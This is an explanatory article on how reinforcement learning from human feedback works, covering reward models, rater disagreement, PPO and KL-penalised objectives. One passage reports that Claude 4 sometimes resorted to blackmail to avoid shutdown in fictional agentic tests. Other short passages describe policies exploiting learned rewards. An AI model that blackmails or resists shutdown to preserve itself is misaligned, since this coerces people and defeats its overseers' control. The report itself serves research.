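# How reinforcement learning from human feedback shapes pretrained model behaviour

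## Pretrained models and the idea of training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes how a language model behaves by training it on people's preferences. People compare the model's answers to the same request and mark the better ones. A second model learns to predict those choices and gives each answer a score, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. They use RLHF to turn a system that only continues text into one that responds to what a user asks.

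### What a pretrained model does

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process produces a passage of any length.

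The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run a very large body of writing through the model, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The result is a pretrained model, or base model. Predicting so much text well requires knowledge of grammar, many facts and some understanding of how arguments and computer programs work, so a base model contains much useful knowledge. But pretraining does not train it to treat its input as a request.

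OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to carry out a user's task. OpenAI illustrated the difference with a prompt (the text a user supplies) asking for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, began its answer with people going to the moon.

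GPT-3's continuation is a reasonable prediction about web text, because a line like that one could easily come from a list of exercises, where the most likely next line is another exercise. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, pointed out in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is a different task from safely doing what a user wants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trace invented facts, toxic text and ignored instructions to the same mismatch.

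Users of GPT-3 had a workaround, which was to write the prompt so that a good answer became the most likely continuation. For instance, they could put several questions with sample answers before their own question. This took skill, and it did not change the model's underlying tendency.

### From imitation to reward

Fine-tuning changes the tendency itself by training a pretrained model further on a smaller, more selective dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains to predict those answers token by token, much as it did in pretraining. This is enough to make a model answer a question instead of adding to a list.

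Imitation has limits, though, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes three of them for summarization. The training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as using a different synonym. It also trains the model to match every demonstration, including the careless ones. Finally, a model trained only on text written by people must build on its own text when it is used, so it drifts into situations its training never covered, and the quality can drop.

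Reinforcement learning does not need example answers for the model to copy. The model produces an answer, the answer is given a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, which means that it defines a probability distribution over possible answers for each prompt. A base model is already a policy in this sense, because it can take the prompt as the beginning of a text and generate the rest. Assigning the reward is the hard part, because a task such as explaining the moon landing to a child has no built-in score like the one in a video game.

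RLHF gets its reward signal from people, in three stages. First, raters write demonstrations, and developers fine-tune the pretrained model to imitate them. Second, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to each of many prompts, raters say which they prefer, and developers train a reward model to predict those preferences and give any answer a single score. Third, the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, answers new prompts without raters. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from the original fine-tuned model. Developers can then repeat the last two stages with new comparisons of the improved policy's answers. "Rater" here means anyone whose judgement is used as a training signal, which includes the paid contractors in the early experiments and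 can include users who click thumbs-up.

### Where the method came from

Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts from tasks whose goal nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A simple hand-written reward for such a task often produces behaviour that earns the reward without achieving the goal. Demonstration fails when a person cannot perform the behaviour, for instance when a robot has many joints and a body very different from a human's. Having a person score everything the system does would take too much human time, since such systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

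In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on a reward learned from human preferences, rather than on human feedback directly. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a neural network to these choices to predict reward, and the agent trained on the predictions while new comparisons kept coming in. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment was enough for it to learn most of the test tasks, including Atari games and simulated locomotion, without access to the true score. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Other researchers had been learning from human ratings and rankings for years, but on much simpler problems. The 2017 work reduced the human effort needed, because a person only had to recognise good behaviour,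 and only occasionally.

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The attempt would have failed without pretraining, which meant that the model could already write and the raters only had to steer it. The raters saw four continuations of a passage and chose the best. Training on 5,000 of these choices was enough to make the text more cheerful or richer in physical description, and raters preferred the tuned model's output to the original's 86% of the time.

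Training the models to summarise took 60,000 choices by raters and worked less well. Ziegler and colleagues call the resulting models "smart copiers" because they copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy, with no mention of copying, and some may have looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. They preferred the models' summaries to those written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the article. Raters also often disagreed with the researchers who had hired them. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, a rater and a researcher agreed 46% of the time and two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

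Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team at OpenAI, tried to fix this. They gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and kept measuring agreement. When choosing between two summaries, raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the summaries of a larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

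The result mattered beyond Reddit because researchers had usually trained summarisers to reproduce reference summaries and graded them with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap that tracks human judgement poorly. Stiennon and colleagues instead trained on human judgement itself, or at least on a closer proxy for it.

Each of these systems did one job, but Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's interface, including stories, brainstorming, rewriting and questions of fact. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so raters wrote the first batch themselves. Raters clearly preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3, and by January 2022 OpenAI had made it the default model for customers. The procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed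 them. Ouyang and colleagues did not present those preferences as human values in general.

### One kind of training among several

In 2026, preference training is one of several methods developers use after pretraining, in the stage called post-training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three kinds of reinforcement learning, which differ in where the reward comes from. In RLHF, it comes from human preferences. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the solution to a mathematics problem with the known answer. For a rubric reward, an AI model judges an answer against each criterion in an explicit list, and the developer combines the verdicts into a score. Rubrics can be used for open-ended tasks that no automatic check can settle, but they make training depend heavily on the quality of the AI judge. According to *PaperGym* (2026), verifiable rewards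 have become the dominant approach for reasoning.

Mathematics suits a checker because everyone agrees on what counts as success. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts this with being "helpful and safe", where the right behaviour depends on context and on value judgements that intelligence alone does not supply. To address this difficulty, OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and trains them towards that description and evaluates them against it. Anthropic has a counterpart for its Claude models, and it presented its first "constitution" as a way to give a model explicit values in place of those that large-scale human feedback sets implicitly. This is a fair point, because nobody can read the values implied by thousands of individual choices off the data or amend them line by line.

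Written specifications have not replaced human raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes pretraining followed by post-training towards the values in the constitution. It also states that Anthropic uses crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers describe how they trained the company's models, shows most clearly how the balance has shifted. For Claude 4, the company's 2025 generation, the vast majority of the training data for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour was ordinary chat-based RLHF data. This worked well enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but it worked badly in fictional tests where the model acted as an agent with access to software tools. In those tests, Claude 4 sometimes resorted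 to blackmail to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov and colleagues favour the explanation that, in situations post-training covers thinly, the model reverts to what pretraining would predict and continues the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. This remains a hypothesis, but their retraining experiments support it, as does their finding that the bad behaviour became more frequent when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Anthropic's current training method combines AI-written documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, supervised fine-tuning on carefully reasoned answers, and a more varied set of reinforcement learning tasks. It uses AI feedback throughout. In one of the most effective datasets, for example, Claude rewrote the example answers to fit the constitution better.

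OpenAI notes that instruction-following, safety limits, personality and the expression of uncertainty often require different techniques, and it deliberately leaves the details of training out of the Model Spec. An outsider therefore cannot tell from that document how much of a model's behaviour comes from raters.

### Three gaps between the score and the goal

Preference training relies on raters' stated preferences to indicate what is good for people, and on a reward model to predict those preferences. Raters may prefer responses that aren't good for people, and the reward model may predict their preferences incorrectly.

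The reward model only estimates what raters would choose. Because it has learned from a limited set of answers, a policy trained heavily against it can produce answers that score well but that no rater would pick. Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem in 2017 and found that collecting new comparisons during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

Raters can also miss errors or prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and even a reward model that predicted their preferences perfectly would reproduce these mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues observed that the facts a summariser makes up are fairly easy to spot and do little harm, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

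Even a rater who has the facts right may approve of a response today and regret it next month. Immediate approval is a rating given before the consequences are known, while considered preference is what the person endorses after reflecting on those consequences. For example, someone can enjoy reading advice about a job or a quarrel and be worse off for following it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) builds this distinction into its definition of helpfulness, which excludes "pleasing the user" as an aim and calls for care for people's "deep interests and intentions". This gap is the hardest of the three to measure because the usual measure is the person's own rating, which may not reflect their considered preference.

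## How comparisons between answers become a reward

In RLHF, the reward begins with a person ranking a few answers. Ouyang and colleagues documented this process in unusual detail for InstructGPT, publishing the sizes of their datasets, parts of their instructions to raters and the formula that turned rankings into scores.

### From a ranking to a list of pairs

OpenAI used a different set of prompts for each stage of training InstructGPT. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, each with an answer written by a contractor. OpenAI trained the reward model on another 33,000 prompts, each with contractors' rankings of several answers. Reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Contractors wrote most of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning. Customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website supplied about 80% of the reward-model prompts and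 all of the prompts for reinforcement learning.

One of the paper's sample prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. For a prompt like this, a contractor saw four to nine answers. The contractor rated each answer's quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. The contractor then ranked all the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs and dropped the ties. Four answers give six pairs and nine give 36, so the reward model trained on roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts.

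OpenAI instructed contractors to favour answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Being helpful included answering the question the user meant to ask, even if they had worded it badly. When these aims conflicted, contractors were to put helpfulness first while labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first while evaluating the finished models. The reward model therefore learned from different priorities from those OpenAI used to judge the finished models. Contractors also had to guess what customers wanted from prompts the contractors had not written, without seeing where the answers would be used.

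OpenAI had screened the contractors partly on how often they agreed with researchers about rankings and about which texts were sensitive, with a soft cutoff of 75%. Even so, two contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. To save money, OpenAI usually had one contractor label each comparison, so a pair that would have split a larger group of raters 60:40 normally entered the data as a plain win for one answer.

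### Fitting scores to choices

To get from wins and losses to scores, OpenAI used the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Conversely, if A wins with probability p, the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so a 60:40 split implies a gap of ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

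The reward model has to produce these scores for answers that no rater has seen. OpenAI built it from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, replacing the final layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number. The model reads a prompt and one answer and returns r. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it predicted the rater's choice. As Ouyang and colleagues define it, the loss for one pair is

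loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where w is the answer the rater preferred and l is the other one. The model's total loss is an average over all the pairs. The loss is small when the model already expected the rater's choice and large when it expected the opposite:

| Score gap, r_A − r_B | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss if the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
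| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The size of the push equals the probability the model assigned to the answer the rater rejected. When A's score is 2 higher than B's, a rater who picks A widens the gap with a push of 0.12, while one who picks B narrows it with a push of 0.88. If 60 of 100 raters pick A, the pushes balance at a gap of 0.41. If all 100 pick A, they never balance, and the gap keeps growing until something else stops it.

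The training data rarely contains 100 verdicts on the same pair, so the model has to estimate from similar pairs how raters would divide, and it can easily memorise individual verdicts instead. OpenAI found that going through the data more than once made the reward model worse on new comparisons. Even a single pass had this effect when the pairs were shuffled together, because each answer appeared in up to eight of them. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed the problem. In a later test, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose data they had trained on, about as often as one contractor agreed with another.

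### What a single score leaves out

Only differences between scores affect the loss. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predictions, so comparisons alone cannot show whether the winning answer was good or just less bad than the others. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the demonstrations written by contractors averaged 0.

The model also assumes that gaps between scores add up. If A beats B by 1 point and B beats C by 1 point, A must beat C by 2. But people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of single scores can reproduce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. A rater might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for tone and C over A because it is shorter.

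The reward model's loss leaves out much of what a rater notices. InstructGPT's contractors recorded whether an answer made up facts, but the loss uses only which answer the rater preferred. Some newer datasets record more. MultiPref, a public collection of about 10,000 pairs, includes whether each preference was clear or slight and how long the rater took. *ResponseRank* (2025) proposes a way to learn the strength of preferences and uses MultiPref, but it leaves out ties, which make up 26% of the annotations.

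The consequences of an answer are missing too, because raters make their choice before anyone has acted on it.

The score also doesn't show how much raters disagreed. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula: each answer has a value that is the same for everyone, and each rater adds a random personal bias. Under these assumptions, disagreement is noise that averages out with more data.

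Evidence from real datasets contradicts this. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several raters had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where every preference was slight. In samples of these disagreements, more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. For example, raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

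The same study found that reward models scored the winning answer higher by about as much when raters were divided as when they agreed. One Bradley–Terry model, trained on majority verdicts, gave the answer it scored higher a 66% chance of winning even when most raters had called the pair a tie. Training on every rater's verdict did not solve the problem. In theory, it should produce small score gaps for divided pairs, but only if the model can predict from the text that people will disagree. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each answer better distinguished divided pairs from agreed ones.

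Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and all pairs equally likely to be compared, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives. The Borda count reflects how many people prefer an answer but not how much it matters to them. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot then mentions the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students badly.

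Suppose 80% of raters are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit when the answer covers the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Covering the grant would raise the average benefit by 1.2 units. But the answer that omits the grant wins 80% of comparisons, so it scores higher by ln(4), or about 1.39.

Developers cannot easily recover the two groups afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices pooled from different types of rater are not enough to identify the types, and that this requires rankings of at least three answers. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at least four, but the loss splits each ranking into separate pairs, which discards the information about which choices came from the same ranking.

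### Whose preferences the reward model learns

Ouyang and colleagues name several groups whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. The contractors who rated answers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled difficult cases. They suspect that the model hedges on simple questions partly because they told the contractors to reward humility about what is known. The prompts were chosen by OpenAI's customers, who came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees.

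To check whether InstructGPT had only learned the preferences of its 40 contractors, OpenAI hired more raters who had produced none of the training data. These new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models' accuracy in predicting raters' preferences fell only slightly, from 72.4% for raters in the training groups to 69.6% for those in the group left out.

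These results are good evidence that the model had not simply fitted the preferences of a few individuals. They are weaker evidence about the wider public, because the new raters came from the same hiring companies. Raters could also easily agree that InstructGPT was better than GPT-3, since GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task.

Later research recruited more varied raters and asked harder questions. Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, 2025). People who rated the same answer disagreed in about 85% of cases. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

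The researchers then trained a model on each group's ratings, using a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. These models differed by 3 to 5 percentage points on measures of toxicity and emotional awareness. How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority vote.

Demographic groups are a crude guide to what a person will prefer, and agreement within each of Ali and colleagues' groups was low. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters' moral values and individual rating habits predict their safety judgements better than demographics do, but this information is expensive to collect. Hiring a representative sample of raters therefore helps, although a reward model that gives each answer one score will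 still average their views.

Raters can also choose only among the answers they see. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. People's preferences varied widely along two dimensions from international values surveys. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

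When researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, 60–80% of the sets contained no traditional answer or no security-minded one. A grieving person who would like a reply that draws on their faith cannot express this by choosing among four secular replies. Asking one model to write four answers representing diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. The researchers used this approach to collect a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

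The reward also depends on what raters are asked to judge. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons, but its raters ranked answers by how engaging they were, so the reward estimated how engaging an answer was. To keep the model from learning superficial habits, Meta filtered out pairs whose answers differed too much in length or in number of emojis.

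### When the rater's own state changes

This account has so far treated each rater's preferences as fixed, but they could shift during the work. Some raters read about abuse, self-harm and violence, often under time pressure and with little support. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that sustained strain makes raters favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and that the reward model learns this preference as if it were a judgement of quality.

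The paper assumes, for illustration, that 20% of comparisons come from raters under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. The overall preference for that reply then rises by 3 points. For an evenly matched pair, the probability of choosing it moves from 0.50 to 0.53, which gives it a reward lead of about 0.12. This is small for one pair, but it would recur across a class of prompts, and collecting more data under the same conditions would not remove it.

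Shared working conditions would also make the raters' judgements less independent. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between judgements within each group, their data would be about as informative as judgements from 48 independent raters. The estimate of the average preference would be less precise, but the 3-point shift would not change.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured any of this in real preference data. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they say that direct evidence about people who rank answers is limited. One of their five predictions is that raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing material. Only companies with records of individual raters could check this. The other four concern patterns in models' answers, such as validation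 being strongest for prompts about trauma and loneliness.

The paper also outlines a pilot study with 200 prompts and three successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, but reports no results. Even a positive result would show only that the proposed measures can detect differences in emotional style, not that strained raters caused them.

Still, the usual checks could miss the bias this hypothesis describes. Developers often test a reward model on comparisons they have held back from training. If the same workforce made those comparisons under the same conditions, the reward model could score well while reproducing the bias. InstructGPT's test with new raters has a similar limitation, since the same companies supplied both groups of raters.

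### AI judges and users' reactions

The Bradley–Terry loss needs a winner and a loser but doesn't depend on who chose them, so developers can replace the contractor with a language model. For Tülu 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for newly generated comparisons. An AI judge is cheaper and does not get tired, but it has its own tendencies, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that these could pass to the new model through the labels. They would also look for signs of this in their pilot.

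*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that the ratings GPT-4 gave as an AI judge in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, often conflicted with the scores of a specialised reward model. This does not show which was wrong. *Diverging Preferences* found that AI judges consistently picked a winner even when people were divided, and so penalised models for reasonable choices such as asking what an unclear request meant.

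A thumbs-up applies to one answer and does not compare it with another, so users' reactions need a slightly different formula. Developers train a classifier to predict how likely a user is to react to an answer in a certain way, and they can use this prediction as a reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction. They added the prediction to a safety reward and a helpfulness reward, the latter based on a Bradley–Terry model of trained raters' choices. In a live test, the version with the most weight on Love received 28% more Love reactions than the version with none, but it scored lower on helpfulness and safety.

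These data come from an unusual group of raters. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a Love reaction, often at the end of a friendly conversation. The classifier treated every other message as a negative example, although most of the users who received those messages had expressed no opinion. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom give refusals a Love reaction.

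Nie and colleagues were more cautious with the same kind of data. They tried predicting five user behaviours, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. The signals remained noisy after extensive filtering, so trained raters' comparisons stayed the main reward. The team used only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation, and only to choose example answers for further training. They describe how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

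## How the reward shifts the model's probabilities

The reward model only scores answers, so a training algorithm has to use those scores to adjust the language model's probabilities. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm that its researchers had published in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari games.

### One training step

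A step begins with one of the 31,000 unlabelled prompts. The policy generates an answer, and the reward model gives it a score, say 1.5.

The training program then charges the policy for drifting. It runs the same answer through the reference model, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which the policy started, and compares the two models' probabilities for each token. The charge for a token is

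β × ln(policy's probability / reference model's probability)

Ouyang and colleagues set β, which scales the penalty, to 0.02. If a token has a probability of 0.50 under the policy and 0.25 under the reference model, the penalty is 0.02 × ln 2, or about 0.014. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model raises the reward slightly. For an answer of 100 tokens, each 10% more likely than under the reference model, the penalties add up to about 0.19, which cuts the reward from 1.5 to 1.31. The KL penalty is named after the KL divergence, which is the total log ratio averaged over many of the policy's answers.

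Finally, the program updates the policy's parameters to raise the probability of tokens in answers that did better than expected and lower the probability of tokens in answers that did worse. The updated policy then generates the next batch of answers. InstructGPT's training processed 256,000 answers in 500 rounds of 512, using each prompt about eight times. During these updates, the model also trained on ordinary pretraining text to limit drops in its scores on standard language tests.

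### What PPO adds

The reward model scores only complete answers, so the training program has to estimate how much each token contributed. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes a common arrangement in which the score is added at the last token, while every token has its own KL penalty. A separate network, the value function, takes the answer so far and predicts the total reward still to come. The program compares what happened with this prediction, and the difference, called the advantage, determines whether a token's probability goes up or down. An answer that scores 1.5 on a prompt where the policy usually scores 2 therefore tends to make its tokens less likely. OpenAI started InstructGPT's value function from a copy of the reward model.

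PPO uses a value function, as earlier methods did, and adds a limit on how much one batch of answers can change the policy. Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so making several updates from the same batch is more efficient. But after the first update, the answers come from an outdated version of the policy, and further updates can push the policy much too far.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced clipping, which limits the credit for changing a token's probability. The algorithm tracks the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With the usual setting of 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.30 in a good answer gets no further credit for rising above 0.36. In a bad answer, it gets no further credit for falling below 0.24. The limit does not apply when a probability has moved in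 the wrong direction, so later updates can still correct it.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty between successive policies averaged 0.74, and the version with no limit averaged −0.39, largely because it failed badly on one task. Overshooting is also a danger when training language models, although robot control is very different from writing.

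Clipping limits how far the model's probabilities move within one batch, but small movements accumulate. A token whose probability starts at 0.10 and rises by 20% in each of ten batches ends at 0.62. Clipping therefore does not replace the KL penalty, which penalizes the total drift from the reference model.

### The objective and its ideal solution

The whole procedure aims to maximise

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

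where π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model and E[r] is the average reward of the policy's answers. For a single prompt, the KL divergence is the sum over all possible answers y of π(y)·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). Its unit is the nat, because it uses natural logarithms.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Written as one sum over answers, the objective is

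J(π) = Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Since r(y) equals β·ln(exp(r(y)/β)), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·ln(π(y) / [π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)])

The terms in square brackets are positive but do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Replacing the bracket with Z·π*(y) gives

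J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The policy doesn't affect the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same result using calculus and describes π* as the starting policy exponentially tilted by the reward.

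Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with starting probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the tilt multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, giving 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the second row of the table.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
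| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| β = 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

With β = 1, the best-scoring answer, C, is still not the most common one, because its starting probability was low. Always giving C would earn the full reward of 2 but incur a KL penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The untrained model does better, with a total of 0.50, and the ideal policy gets 0.77.

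Adding the same number to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies Z and each answer's unnormalized probability by the same factor. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. This matters for whether the training can add abilities or only bring out existing ones. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but many useful answers start very close to it.

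### How hard the reward pushes

For any two answers, the formula reduces to a rule about their relative odds:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r_A − r_B) is the odds that a rater prefers A to B. If the two answers start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer A, the ideal policy with β = 1 produces A and B in a 60:40 ratio. A much smaller β makes the policy almost always choose A over B. At β = 0.05, the fixed value that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports for most of its runs, the ratio is about 3,300 to 1. At InstructGPT's 0.02, it is about 640 million to 1.

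InstructGPT almost certainly never came close to such ratios in 500 rounds. But the calculation shows that training with the usual settings pushes the policy toward whichever answer the reward model scores slightly higher, rather than toward reproducing the spread of raters' opinions. The length of training determines how far the policy moves in that direction.

### Why reward alone collapses onto one answer

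Without the penalty, the ideal policy would give only the top-scoring answer. Moving probability from a lower-scoring answer to the top-scoring one always raises the average reward, and each equal shift raises it by the same amount, so the gains stop only when the top answer has all the probability. If several answers tie for first place, the policy can drop all but one of them without lowering the average reward.

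In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) stress that this collapse happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the algorithm explores every possible answer. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation and dialogue in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and less varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also attributes the collapse to the objective, whereas researchers have commonly blamed poor exploration or weak penalties.

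Korbak and colleagues point out that a full distribution over answers shows how uncertain the model is and allows methods that compare several sampled answers, which often beat taking the single most likely one. They concede that there is a case for saying a user who wants a summary needs only the best one.

The KL penalty prevents complete collapse because lowering an answer's probability brings less benefit as the answer becomes rarer. Near zero, the penalty for removing the remaining probability always outweighs the gain in reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal solution therefore assigns a probability above zero to every answer the reference model could produce, and concludes that this solution avoids collapse.

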